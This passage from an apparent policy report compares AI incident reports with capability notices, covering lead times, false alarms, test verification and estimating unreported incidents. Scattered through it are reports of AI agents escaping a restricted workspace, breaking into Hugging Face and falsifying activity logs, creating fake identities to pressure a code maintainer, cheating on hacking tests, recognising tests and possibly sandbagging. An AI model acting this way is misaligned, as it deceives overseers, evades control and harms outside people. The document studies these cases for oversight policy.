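The Forum's first objection is about the volume of reports. If five developers each had 80 escapes like this in a year, a federal office would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small team could read. But clause A also covers attempts. With 50 failed attempts for every escape, the office would receive more than 20,000 reports a year, or about 55 a day. The objection is therefore much stronger against H.R. 9477 than against LawAI's rule. It also depends on officials being unable to sort the reports by computer or let developers send routine attempts in batches.

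The second objection assumes that companies would voluntarily share the same information and that a legal duty to report would stop them. Neither is certain. Companies share what they choose, and warnings shared only among the Forum's members do not reach other firms or officials. Companies' fear of penalties depends on how a law treats their reports. H.R. 9477 would largely prevent governments and courts from using the reports against the developer. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such protection, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and then sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. That risk would give a developer a good reason to describe Tern's hour on the wrong server as a software bug.

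LawAI's approach also assumes that the developer will notice the escape and describe it honestly, although outsiders would have little chance of discovering an escape that it didn't report. It assumes, too, that officials can act on an ambiguous report. They could ask other developers whether their agents can reach stray passwords, but only if the report explained how Tern got out, which California's form does not require.

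Gomez and Machado's criteria fall between these positions. They would call for immediate escalation of the escape and the theft of 10 April, and could justify an alert for the attack on the water company. Officials would judge most other events by severity, including patterns of events that look minor individually. This would keep the number of urgent reports small without making anyone wait for casualties.

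Both approaches need definitions that officials can apply quickly, and these may take years to write. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022 and that a reportable incident still had no settled definition four years later. There are also no agreed tests for loss of control or for a model's ability to help with weapons. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of outside assessors, and what counts as a significant change to a model or framework, but it would not require a rule defining loss of control.

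## Which report gives governments time to act

Wherever legislators set the trigger for reporting, a report helps prevent harm only if officials receive it in time to act. How much time they need depends on the danger. Three months' warning would be more than enough to cut off a hacker's account, which a company can do within minutes, but nearly useless for replacing encryption, a job US agencies have until 2035 to finish.

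### The argument for early notice

The claim that capability notices give governments time to act needs four premises:

1. The model has the dangerous ability before anyone suffers harm from it.
2. Tests find the ability while there is still time to act.
3. The developer sends the notice to someone who can use it.
4. A defence exists, and defenders can put it in place in less time than remains.

A model must gain a dangerous ability before it can cause harm with it, but the time between the two may be short. Tern's developer found the ability to take over a power network 102 days before the blackout, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the test was still running. Some harms also need no new ability. Ten thousand swindlers using an ordinary chatbot to write more convincing letters can do a lot of damage, even though the model has crossed no threshold.

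Tests find an ability in time only if someone runs them early enough. Company frameworks mostly tie testing to a model's release, but staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. An ability can also appear after release, when a customer connects the model to better tools than the testers had. The developer would then have nothing to report until it tested again. Even a well-timed test can miss an ability.

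In the United States, giving notice is voluntary, because no law in force requires it and the leading companies' frameworks contain no firm promise to do so. The time gained also depends on who receives the notice. If a developer tells the White House on 1 March and the engineers who run the power networks hear on 1 April, the engineers have lost a month, however prompt the developer was.

The premise about defence varies most from one danger to another. Engineers may be able to repair a software flaw in a week, but officials preparing for a new pathogen might have to develop, manufacture and distribute a treatment without knowing which pathogen to expect. A developer that holds back its release postpones the harm but does not speed up any of this work.

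### A worked example

Lead time, the date of the harm minus the date of the notice, is useful only if it is longer than the time the defence takes.

Suppose that on day 1 a developer tests a new model, finds that it can take over a common type of hospital computer system, and notifies officials the same day. It releases the model on day 25. On day 60, criminals use it to shut down the computers of a group of hospitals. The hospitals need 45 days to install and check a fix.

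The notice has a lead time of 59 days, 14 more than the hospitals need. If they start at once, they finish on day 46. Officials could spend almost two weeks checking the notice first, because hospitals that start on day 14 still finish on day 59, the day before the attack.

This margin depends on dates that officials do not control. If the company releases the model on day 10 and the criminals again take 35 days, the attack comes on day 45 and the hospitals are one day short. They would also be one day short if the release date stayed the same but the notice went out on day 16.

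An incident report could not have helped these hospitals. In this scenario, the developer links its model to the attack on day 72, 12 days after it happened, and the criminals attack a second group of hospitals on day 130.

| Report | Day sent | Lead time, attack on day 60 | Lead time, attack on day 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability notice | 1 | 59 days | 129 days |
| Incident report, 72 hours after discovery | 75 | minus 15 days | 55 days |
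| Incident report, 15 days after discovery | 87 | minus 27 days | 43 days |

No reporting deadline would change the result for the first attack. Even if a developer noticed the attack as it began and reported it within the hour, the lead time would still be zero. The deadline does matter for the second attack because a 72-hour report leaves the hospitals ten days to spare, while a 15-day report leaves them two days short.

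The capability notice loses its advantage if the developer's engineers were already using the model before the test. Suppose they had started three weeks earlier. Six days before the test, while looking for data that an engineer had asked for, the model broke into a hospital's network and wiped the patients' records. The capability notice would still go out on day 1, six days after the harm. If the developer had noticed the break-in at once, a 72-hour incident report would have reached officials three days before the capability notice.

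Testing the model before the engineers used it would not have been enough to save the records. The break-in happened 15 days after they started using it, and the hospital needed 45 days' notice, so the notice would have had to go out more than 30 days before anyone in the company used the model. A developer would have to keep a finished model unused for a month. Few would do so voluntarily, although a government might reasonably require it if the ability were dangerous enough.

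### What an incident report can still do

An event may still be going on when the report arrives. If the criminals left software in the hospitals' network that copies 2,000 patient records a day, and officials can stop it as soon as they learn of it, a report on day 75 instead of day 87 would keep 24,000 records from being copied.

A report can also protect the next target. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system based on this idea. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency would coordinate emergency containment where needed, then investigate the cause.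 The agency could order all relevant developers, not just the one that reported, to improve their security.

That definition gives officials more time than the state laws do. If a developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find and exploit software flaws, and a customer then showed that it could, the developer would have to report this within a day, even if the customer was a well-meaning researcher and nobody was harmed. But the proposal covers models only after public release, so it would not have applied to the break-in by the engineers' model. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases before release, to cover internal use.

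Incident reports are enough when each harm is small and similar harms keep recurring. If criminals used a model to steal $100,000 from a different small business every week, they would take $5.2 million in a year. If the fifth theft prompted a report and a fix followed two weeks later, the losses would stop at $700,000. The first seven businesses would still be robbed, but officials would not have to guess in advance which of the model's many abilities would cause trouble.

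Incident reports are not enough when the aim is to prevent the first harm. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release, and a report written afterwards might protect people from a second pathogen but would not help those infected by the first. The state laws' mass-harm category is meant for catastrophes, for which incident reports are least adequate, while the weekly thefts, for which reports would work well, fall far below the thresholds.

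### Claude Mythos Preview and the June executive order

Governments received several warnings in 2026, and the first important one was about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it said the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and exploit them if a user asked, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The UK government's AI Security Institute had access to the model that month. In a later report on newer models, the institute said that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. It is unclear how long before the announcement US or UK officials knew about the model.

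According to the Brennan Center (2026), Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 and a public version called Fable 5 by 12 June. Governments therefore had roughly six to ten weeks between the April announcement and the release of a publicly accessible model from the same line.

American officials spent much of this time arguing about how the government should receive future warnings. President Trump first delayed an executive order that would have set up a voluntary reporting system for advanced models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a reduced version on 2 June. A leaked draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. CSIS thinks this was cut to 30 days probably as a compromise between officials worried about security and those worried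 about burdening industry.

The order creates no duty to notify anyone. It asked agencies to design a framework by 1 August under which developers could consult the government about a model still in development and submit it for testing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, decides which models are advanced enough to qualify. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance.

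The 30 days end with the model's release to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. If those partners then use the model for a month before the public can, officials have about 60 days before general release.

But a government with access to a model still has to find out what is dangerous about it. In the hospital example, officials who received the model 30 days before release and needed three weeks of tests to find the ability would have 44 days left before the attack, one day too few. With the draft's 90 days of access before release, they would have 104 days.

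The order also includes measures meant to shorten the time that defenders need. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) lists an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and wider access to AI defence tools for state and local authorities among the order's measures. If such tools cut the time hospitals need from 45 days to 20, a warning could come 25 days later and still be early enough. Shortening that time may help more than a longer period of access, though it is too early to tell.

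The number of days the framework has gained is not public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realised and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Officials evidently had time with those models. If defenders knew about the models too, what they did with that time remains secret.

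### The Commerce Department's action of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much cruder step, requiring Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control laws. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the action forced the models out of public access altogether and turned a voluntary framework into licensing in practice. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare.

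The government gained 19 days by taking a product off the market. Removing a model can delay misuse because criminals lose access to it, but defenders who were using it to find flaws in their own systems lose access too. No agency appears to have published an account of any repairs made in those 19 days. The department's reasons are also hard to assess. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described its letter as "standardless" and based on contested technical facts.

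The action may have done harm that will not show up until later. A developer that saw a competitor lose its two best models might tell the government less, or tell it later, especially while notices are voluntary. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the companies reported far more alarming news within months.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Much of the encryption that protects banking, messages and websites relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems because future quantum computers might solve some of the older ones. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the older mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had reported these to the US government "promptly", but withheld their methods and the dates of discovery.

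This is the closest real example of a capability notice, although no rule required it and the companies named no threshold. It was also more specific than most capability notices would be, because the companies had identified actual flaws as well as a general ability to find them.

Without the dates, outsiders can only estimate how much time the government gained. VandeHei traces the private talks to the summer. He says Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, that their progress was much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to a Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Anthropic halted its cryptography research in October and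 Google did so in November, both at the NSA's request.

Officials must therefore have known by the end of October, at least 32 days before they warned the public on 2 December. If the first talks in the summer already covered these weaknesses, officials had up to five months. The lead time is still growing, because no attack is known.

The public had already received a weaker hint. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method, and to improve attacks on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, but the post gave readers notice, 127 days before the December warning, that AI models could now do this kind of research.

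Officials used the private period to contain the knowledge. They asked the companies to pause, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Some defenders also learned of the work early. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, saying that his firm had received a briefing.

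The NSA then issued the public warning, sooner than the companies had expected. It told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. Agencies in Britain and Australia and eight technology companies also called for a faster switch, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

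Whether the warning comes in time depends on the defence, which is slow. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an order the president signed in June requires the most valuable federal systems to switch their key exchange by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. Suppose an attacker could exploit the weaknesses from 1 January 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished six months earlier if they kept to their schedule, but an agency working to the 2030 deadline would be about two years late. Five months' warning is a long time for a hospital with a software flaw, but it covers only a small part of this migration.

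The warning came too late for some secrets. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can, and changing the encryption later won't protect messages they have already copied. The notice can still protect what people send from now on and change what they buy. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A buyer who heard this on 2 December could still cancel that week's order.

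An incident report would have been much less useful here. A foreign intelligence service that learned to read other countries' messages would try to keep that secret, and the victims might not find out for years. Reporting deadlines start only when an incident is discovered, so even a short deadline would not help until then.

The NSA now seems to want to be surer of getting the next warning. According to The Jerusalem Post, it is considering requiring companies to show it any significant code-breaking findings first. That would make notice compulsory for one kind of capability, but Reuters could not establish whether the government would make the requirement binding or who would enforce it.

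### False, vague and overtaken warnings

Many early warnings will be false, but how much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose hospitals could spend $20 million on preparations that would prevent an attack from costing them $500 million. They should prepare if there is more than a 4 per cent chance that the warning is true, so it would be reasonable to act even if nine in ten such warnings proved false. If the attack would cost them $25 million, the chance would have to be more than 80 per cent.

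The sum leaves out the fact that people stop listening after several false alarms. It also leaves out the damage from the warning itself. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in the week of the NSA's announcement. On 30 November, two days before the announcement, Anthropic had published a separate theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that quantum computers were still years away from use outside research laboratories and that RSA, which secures much of the internet, was unaffected. When the NSA's warning followed, it was unclear at first whether the agency was referring to the same research.

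That confusion shows that a warning can be too vague to act on. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, write that mixed messages from government and industry left even experts struggling to judge how severe the threat was. On 2 December the NSA urged immediate action on the government's most sensitive networks, while the NSA and two other federal offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because a slow migration must start early even if the attack is distant, but a bank's security manager could easily have read them as contradictory.

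The NSA's warning was still useful, even though it did not identify the weak algorithms. The agency's guidance told operators which methods to remove without saying that anyone had broken them. Prince advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of methods, was affected. Defenders could act on this because the replacement already existed, and they could install it without knowing the flaw in the old methods.

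General warnings about hacking were harder to use. In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said of advanced AI attacks that "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave organisations a similar warning in an open letter on 27 August. An engineer at a water company who read both would know to hurry but not which of a hundred old systems to fix first. The engineer might have known with the test details from a capability notice, if the agency that received the notice was willing to share them.

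Delaying a release also does little good if a rival reaches the same ability. In the hospital example, suppose that another company publishes an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, with the same ability on day 8. The criminals need 35 days, so they attack on day 43, three days before the hospitals finish. This would happen even if the first developer held back its own model for a year. If the rival model came out on day 20, the attack would come on day 55 and the hospitals would be ready, because the fix works whichever model the criminals use.

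Rivals can catch up quickly. On 1 September, 81 days after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the June order, calls the 90 days in the order's earlier draft "more than an entire product cycle".

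Two companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. A pause at three American firms leaves less for a spy to steal, but it does not stop a laboratory elsewhere from working out the same mathematics. The only protection against that is to finish replacing the encryption.

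## Which report is easier to verify

Officials who get a warning in time still have to decide whether to believe it, and they may also worry about warnings that never came. Suppose Tern's developer tells officials in March that Tern took over a mock power network in a test. Officials can check this by trying Tern on their own mock network. But if the developer has kept quiet about another model with the same ability, officials can catch the omission only if they know that model exists.

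Others can check a capability notice by repeating the test behind it, which isn't possible with an incident such as a blackout. Victims and other outsiders can often confirm an incident report, though they may not know what caused the event. Missing reports of either kind are hard to detect, especially when the capability or incident stays inside the company.

### How a capability test goes wrong

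A capability notice depends on a measurement and on a judgement that the result reaches a threshold. The measurement can be too low if testers give the model too few attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a company that tried once would have had a 70 per cent chance of seeing the model fail, and could then have honestly reported that failure. The chance of seeing only failures falls to about a third with three attempts and about 3 per cent with ten.

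Testing effort matters in the same way. AISI has found that agents' measured ability changes when testers let them use more computing power. This is part of the elicitation gap, and it affects whoever checks a notice as much as the company that sends it. A government laboratory with a tenth of the developer's budget could run the same test, see the model fail and wrongly dismiss the notice as a false alarm.

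A success can also mislead. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking tests. A model that reads the answer from a file the testers left behind has shown some skill, but not the one they wanted to measure, so testers have to read the record of what the model did before they trust its score.

A model may also work out that it is in a test. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a closed environment on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. An agent that knows this much could behave differently during tests. If it deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, the testers would miss the ability. AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise. Repeating the test would not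 help much, because a model that holds back when its developer tests it will probably also hold back when a government does.

### One alarm in three

Even a good test produces many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of the models that are truly over a threshold and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that are under it. Suppose also that 5 per cent of models are truly over the threshold. Out of 1,000 models, the test would give these results:

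| | Over the threshold | Under the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Test raises no alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are true, or about one in three. The test wrongly flags a small share of the safe models, but there are 19 times as many safe models as dangerous ones.

An alarm with a one-in-three chance of being true can still be worth acting on. It would justify the hospitals spending $20 million to prepare for an attack that would cost $500 million, but not for one that would cost $25 million, where the alarm would need a more than 80 per cent chance of being true.

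An independent second test would help them. If an outside evaluator retests the 140 flagged models with the same error rates, it will again flag about 41 of the dangerous models and about 10 of the safe ones. The chance that a model flagged twice is dangerous rises to about 81 per cent, just enough to justify preparing for the smaller attack. However, the second test will also clear four or five dangerous models that the first one caught.

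A second test helps only if the two tests make their mistakes for different reasons. If both evaluators use questions that the models saw in training, the second test may flag the same 95 safe models again, and the chance that a flagged model is dangerous will stay at about a third. An evaluator who wants to check a company's finding should therefore write a new test.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 5 per cent of models are over the threshold. Among the newest models from the leading companies, perhaps half are, in which case 90 per cent of alarms would be true. A "cannot rule out" trigger would lower the share of true alarms. If it caught 99 per cent of dangerous models but also flagged 40 per cent of safe ones, and 5 per cent of models were over the threshold, only about one notice in nine would be about a dangerous model. Officials could still want those notices,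 provided they did not treat each one as a confirmed finding.

### The UK institute's tests of Astra

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking on 1 September and later gave its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same rating. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) publicly presented government evidence on both models.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier practice networks had a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, failed every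 time.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a three-quarters chance of success on each run would succeed in 12 out of 12 only about 3 per cent of the time. Sol's failures are also useful evidence, since a test that every model passes cannot confirm that one of them is unusually dangerous.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating, but they do not settle it. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by attacking many real-world systems or by carrying out new kinds of attack. Zero Energy is one imitation network with no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the results are better evidence for the second. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its practice networks before.

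*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, also reports a large improvement, in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges, compared with Sol's 14 per cent, and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", and someone who doubted the Critical rating could cite that result. But both evaluators found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than Sol, which might be all an official needs to know to decide whether to alert electricity companies.

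The check was quick. Constantin reports that AISI spent four days in November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. A successful run took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 12 such runs would cost about $2,000. Building the test network was slower. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to challenge models for much longer. AISI will need a harder network to tell the next models apart.

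AISI also needed versions of the models with their hacking safeguards switched off. A government with only the public version might see a filter block the task and learn nothing about the model's underlying ability.

Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous ability to test directly, because testers can build a fake network and let a model destroy it, whereas they can't release a pathogen to test it. Khan writes that even for cyberattacks there is no agreed method of evaluation, and that OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework would have the government's testing centre develop methods together with the companies it measures. If a developer helps to write the government's test, the test may miss the same things the developer does.

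### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders can't check some claims about AI capabilities by repeating a single test. For example, Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research depends on the company's overall rate of progress, so outsiders need the company's own data to check whether it has been crossed.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

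METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The most concrete evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models.

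Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, falls inside that interval. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. The central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

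A rule with a threshold at 2 would require a notice at 2.01 and none at 1.97, although the uncertainty is many times larger than that difference. METR's access did not produce agreement either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further after reading the assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, a conclusion based partly on forecasts.

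Readers cannot judge between these views for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, which Bot Mutiny lists as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

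The public had only METR's account to rely on, and METR's independence has limits. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

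Even so, outside reviewers can catch problems that readers would miss. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR considered the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. A company's statement can therefore be correct but poorly supported, and a government that checks only the conclusion would miss the weak evidence.

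Officials could still see evidence that is redacted from a public report. Khan suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator, which could also settle disputes over what the public version leaves out. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Officials would need staff who could interpret the evidence, since METR says much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

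### Confirming an event

An incident report describes a past event, and if the event affected outsiders, they can often confirm it without the reporting company's help. Hugging Face detected the July breach before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and had its own records of which datasets the intruder had opened. If OpenAI had reported a different date or a smaller theft, Hugging Face could have contradicted it.

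Outsiders are less able to establish who was responsible. AISI itself had an incident in 2026, when agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny reports that in that test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a volunteer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to approve malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The volunteer could confirm receiving the messages, but probably could not have told from them that an AI model had written them or which institution was running it. Only someone with the test logs could establish that. The incident also shows that outside evaluators who repeat a dangerous test can cause incidents of their own.

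People who agree on the facts of an incident may still disagree about how to classify it. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) presented the Hugging Face breach as an AI system escaping its operators. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, stressed that nobody had told the agents not to do it. If a law had required companies to report any loss of control, OpenAI could have used Kervin's reading to argue that none had occurred, because the agents were pursuing the goal it had set them.

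The company usually has the evidence that might settle such a dispute. Arnold and Llerena would want to know what instructions and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and how much effort it took to stop them. They consider that last point especially important for defining "loss of control" and "deception" in practice. Deception is even harder to establish, because it may depend on what a model intended. In the Hugging Face case, some agents had also falsified parts of the activity records, so even an investigator with complete access would have had to check the logs against other evidence.

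Investigators cannot repeat an incident as exactly as a test, but they can look for the same behaviour under controlled conditions. AISI ran simulations in which models could tamper with software that others rely on, and found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such simulations show how often a model behaves in a certain way, but they cannot prove why it did so on a particular day.

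### Estimating how many incidents are missing

If a company reports 12 incidents in a year, a regulator can check each one and still not know whether there were 12 or 50. A second list, compiled by outsiders, lets the regulator estimate the total. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

Suppose outsiders, such as customers and security researchers, list 6 incidents involving the company's models, and 4 of them are also on the company's list of 12. The company therefore caught two thirds of the incidents that outsiders know about. If it caught two thirds of all incidents, then 12 is two thirds of the total, and the total is about 18. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 12 × 6 ÷ 4 = 18.

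| | On the outsiders' list | Not on the outsiders' list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the company's list | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Not on the company's list | 2 | about 4 | about 6 |
| Total | 6 | about 12 | about 18 |

The regulator would know of 14 separate incidents and could infer that everyone had missed about 4 more. The estimate is rough because the lists are short. An overlap of 3 would give a total of 24, and an overlap of 5 would give about 14.

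The method also assumes that both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and that the regulator can recognise when two entries describe the same event. If the outsiders count minor faults that the company rightly leaves out, the overlap looks too small and the estimate is too high.

The lists must also be independent. Suppose the company added two of the four shared incidents only after outsiders had made them public. Without those two, its list would have had 10 incidents, 2 of them shared, and the estimate would have been 30. Copying from the outsiders' list would have made the company's monitoring look much better than it was.

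The assumption most likely to fail is that every event had the same chance of appearing on at least one of the lists. Outsiders can't see an agent escape from a restricted workspace onto another company server, as Tern did for an hour in April. If 6 of the company's 12 incidents were internal like this one, the regulator should compare only the other 6 with the outsiders' list. That gives an estimate of 6 × 6 ÷ 4, or 9 incidents with outside effects. It gives no estimate of how many internal incidents the company missed.

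A company may miss internal events without hiding anything. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI was using to monitor its own agents until 21 July. OpenAI acknowledged loss-of-control episodes to California's investigators, but that list also came from the company, so it may be incomplete for the same reason.

An auditor could create the missing second list. Suppose the auditor reads a random tenth of the logs from a company's internal agents and finds 5 escapes, 3 of which the company had recorded. The company would be catching about 60 per cent of them. But the auditor would need permission to look for unrecorded events. Khan points out that the yearly audits in OpenAI's federal proposal would test whether a developer follows its own framework, but not whether its published reports are complete.

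### Notices that never arrive, and the incentive not to test

A missing capability notice is harder to find than a missing incident report, because no victim will come forward. If the company never releases the model, no outsider will test it either. Government testers can examine every model on sale and ask why they received no notice about a dangerous one, but by then criminals may be using it.

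Officials could also look for gaps by comparing the notices they receive with a list of large models under development, like the one the EU's computing-power notifications could provide. When one company sends a notice, they could ask its closest rivals for their results on the same kind of test. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in current cryptography, and if only one had come forward, the government would have had good reason to question the other.

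These checks depend on the company having run a test. A duty to report dangerous results may discourage testing, because a company that doesn't test will have nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies have an incentive to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, when a rule ties reporting to those assessments without specifying what they must include.

A company could test its model with a single attempt without breaking any rule. If the model succeeds at an attack 30 per cent of the time, ten attempts will almost certainly lead to a notice, while a single attempt costs less and will avoid one 70 per cent of the time. Staff who believe their model is safe may choose the single attempt because it is faster.

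Incident reporting duties also give companies some reason not to look for problems, since the deadline starts when the company learns of an event and a company with poor monitoring learns of fewer. But a company gains less from poor monitoring here, because incidents have victims. A developer that keeps no logs may still hear about a blackout from the police, whereas nobody will tell it what its unreleased model could do.

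Arnold and Llerena reply that the law should set minimum requirements. To be useful, these would have to specify which models the company must test and when, how many attempts it must make, how much computing power it must allow, and that the safeguards must be off. They would also have to cover models the company uses only internally, since the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never going to be sold.

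This largely answers the problem of companies that do not test. It is less effective against weak testing, because a rule cannot specify everything skilled testers do to bring out a model's abilities, and a fixed test soon goes out of date. Zero Energy took five months to build and failed to stop the first two Astra models that tried it. Regulators could revise the minimum every few months, or have a government laboratory repeat a sample of each company's tests to see whether the laboratory got much higher scores. Neither measure would expose a model that deliberately underperforms no matter who tests it.

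Periodic reporting is the other part of the reply. If a report is due every three months whatever the tests show, a company gains nothing by having no alarming result. Arnold and Llerena add, citing METR among others, that a regular schedule saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. They would also let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that no company suffers for finding problems.

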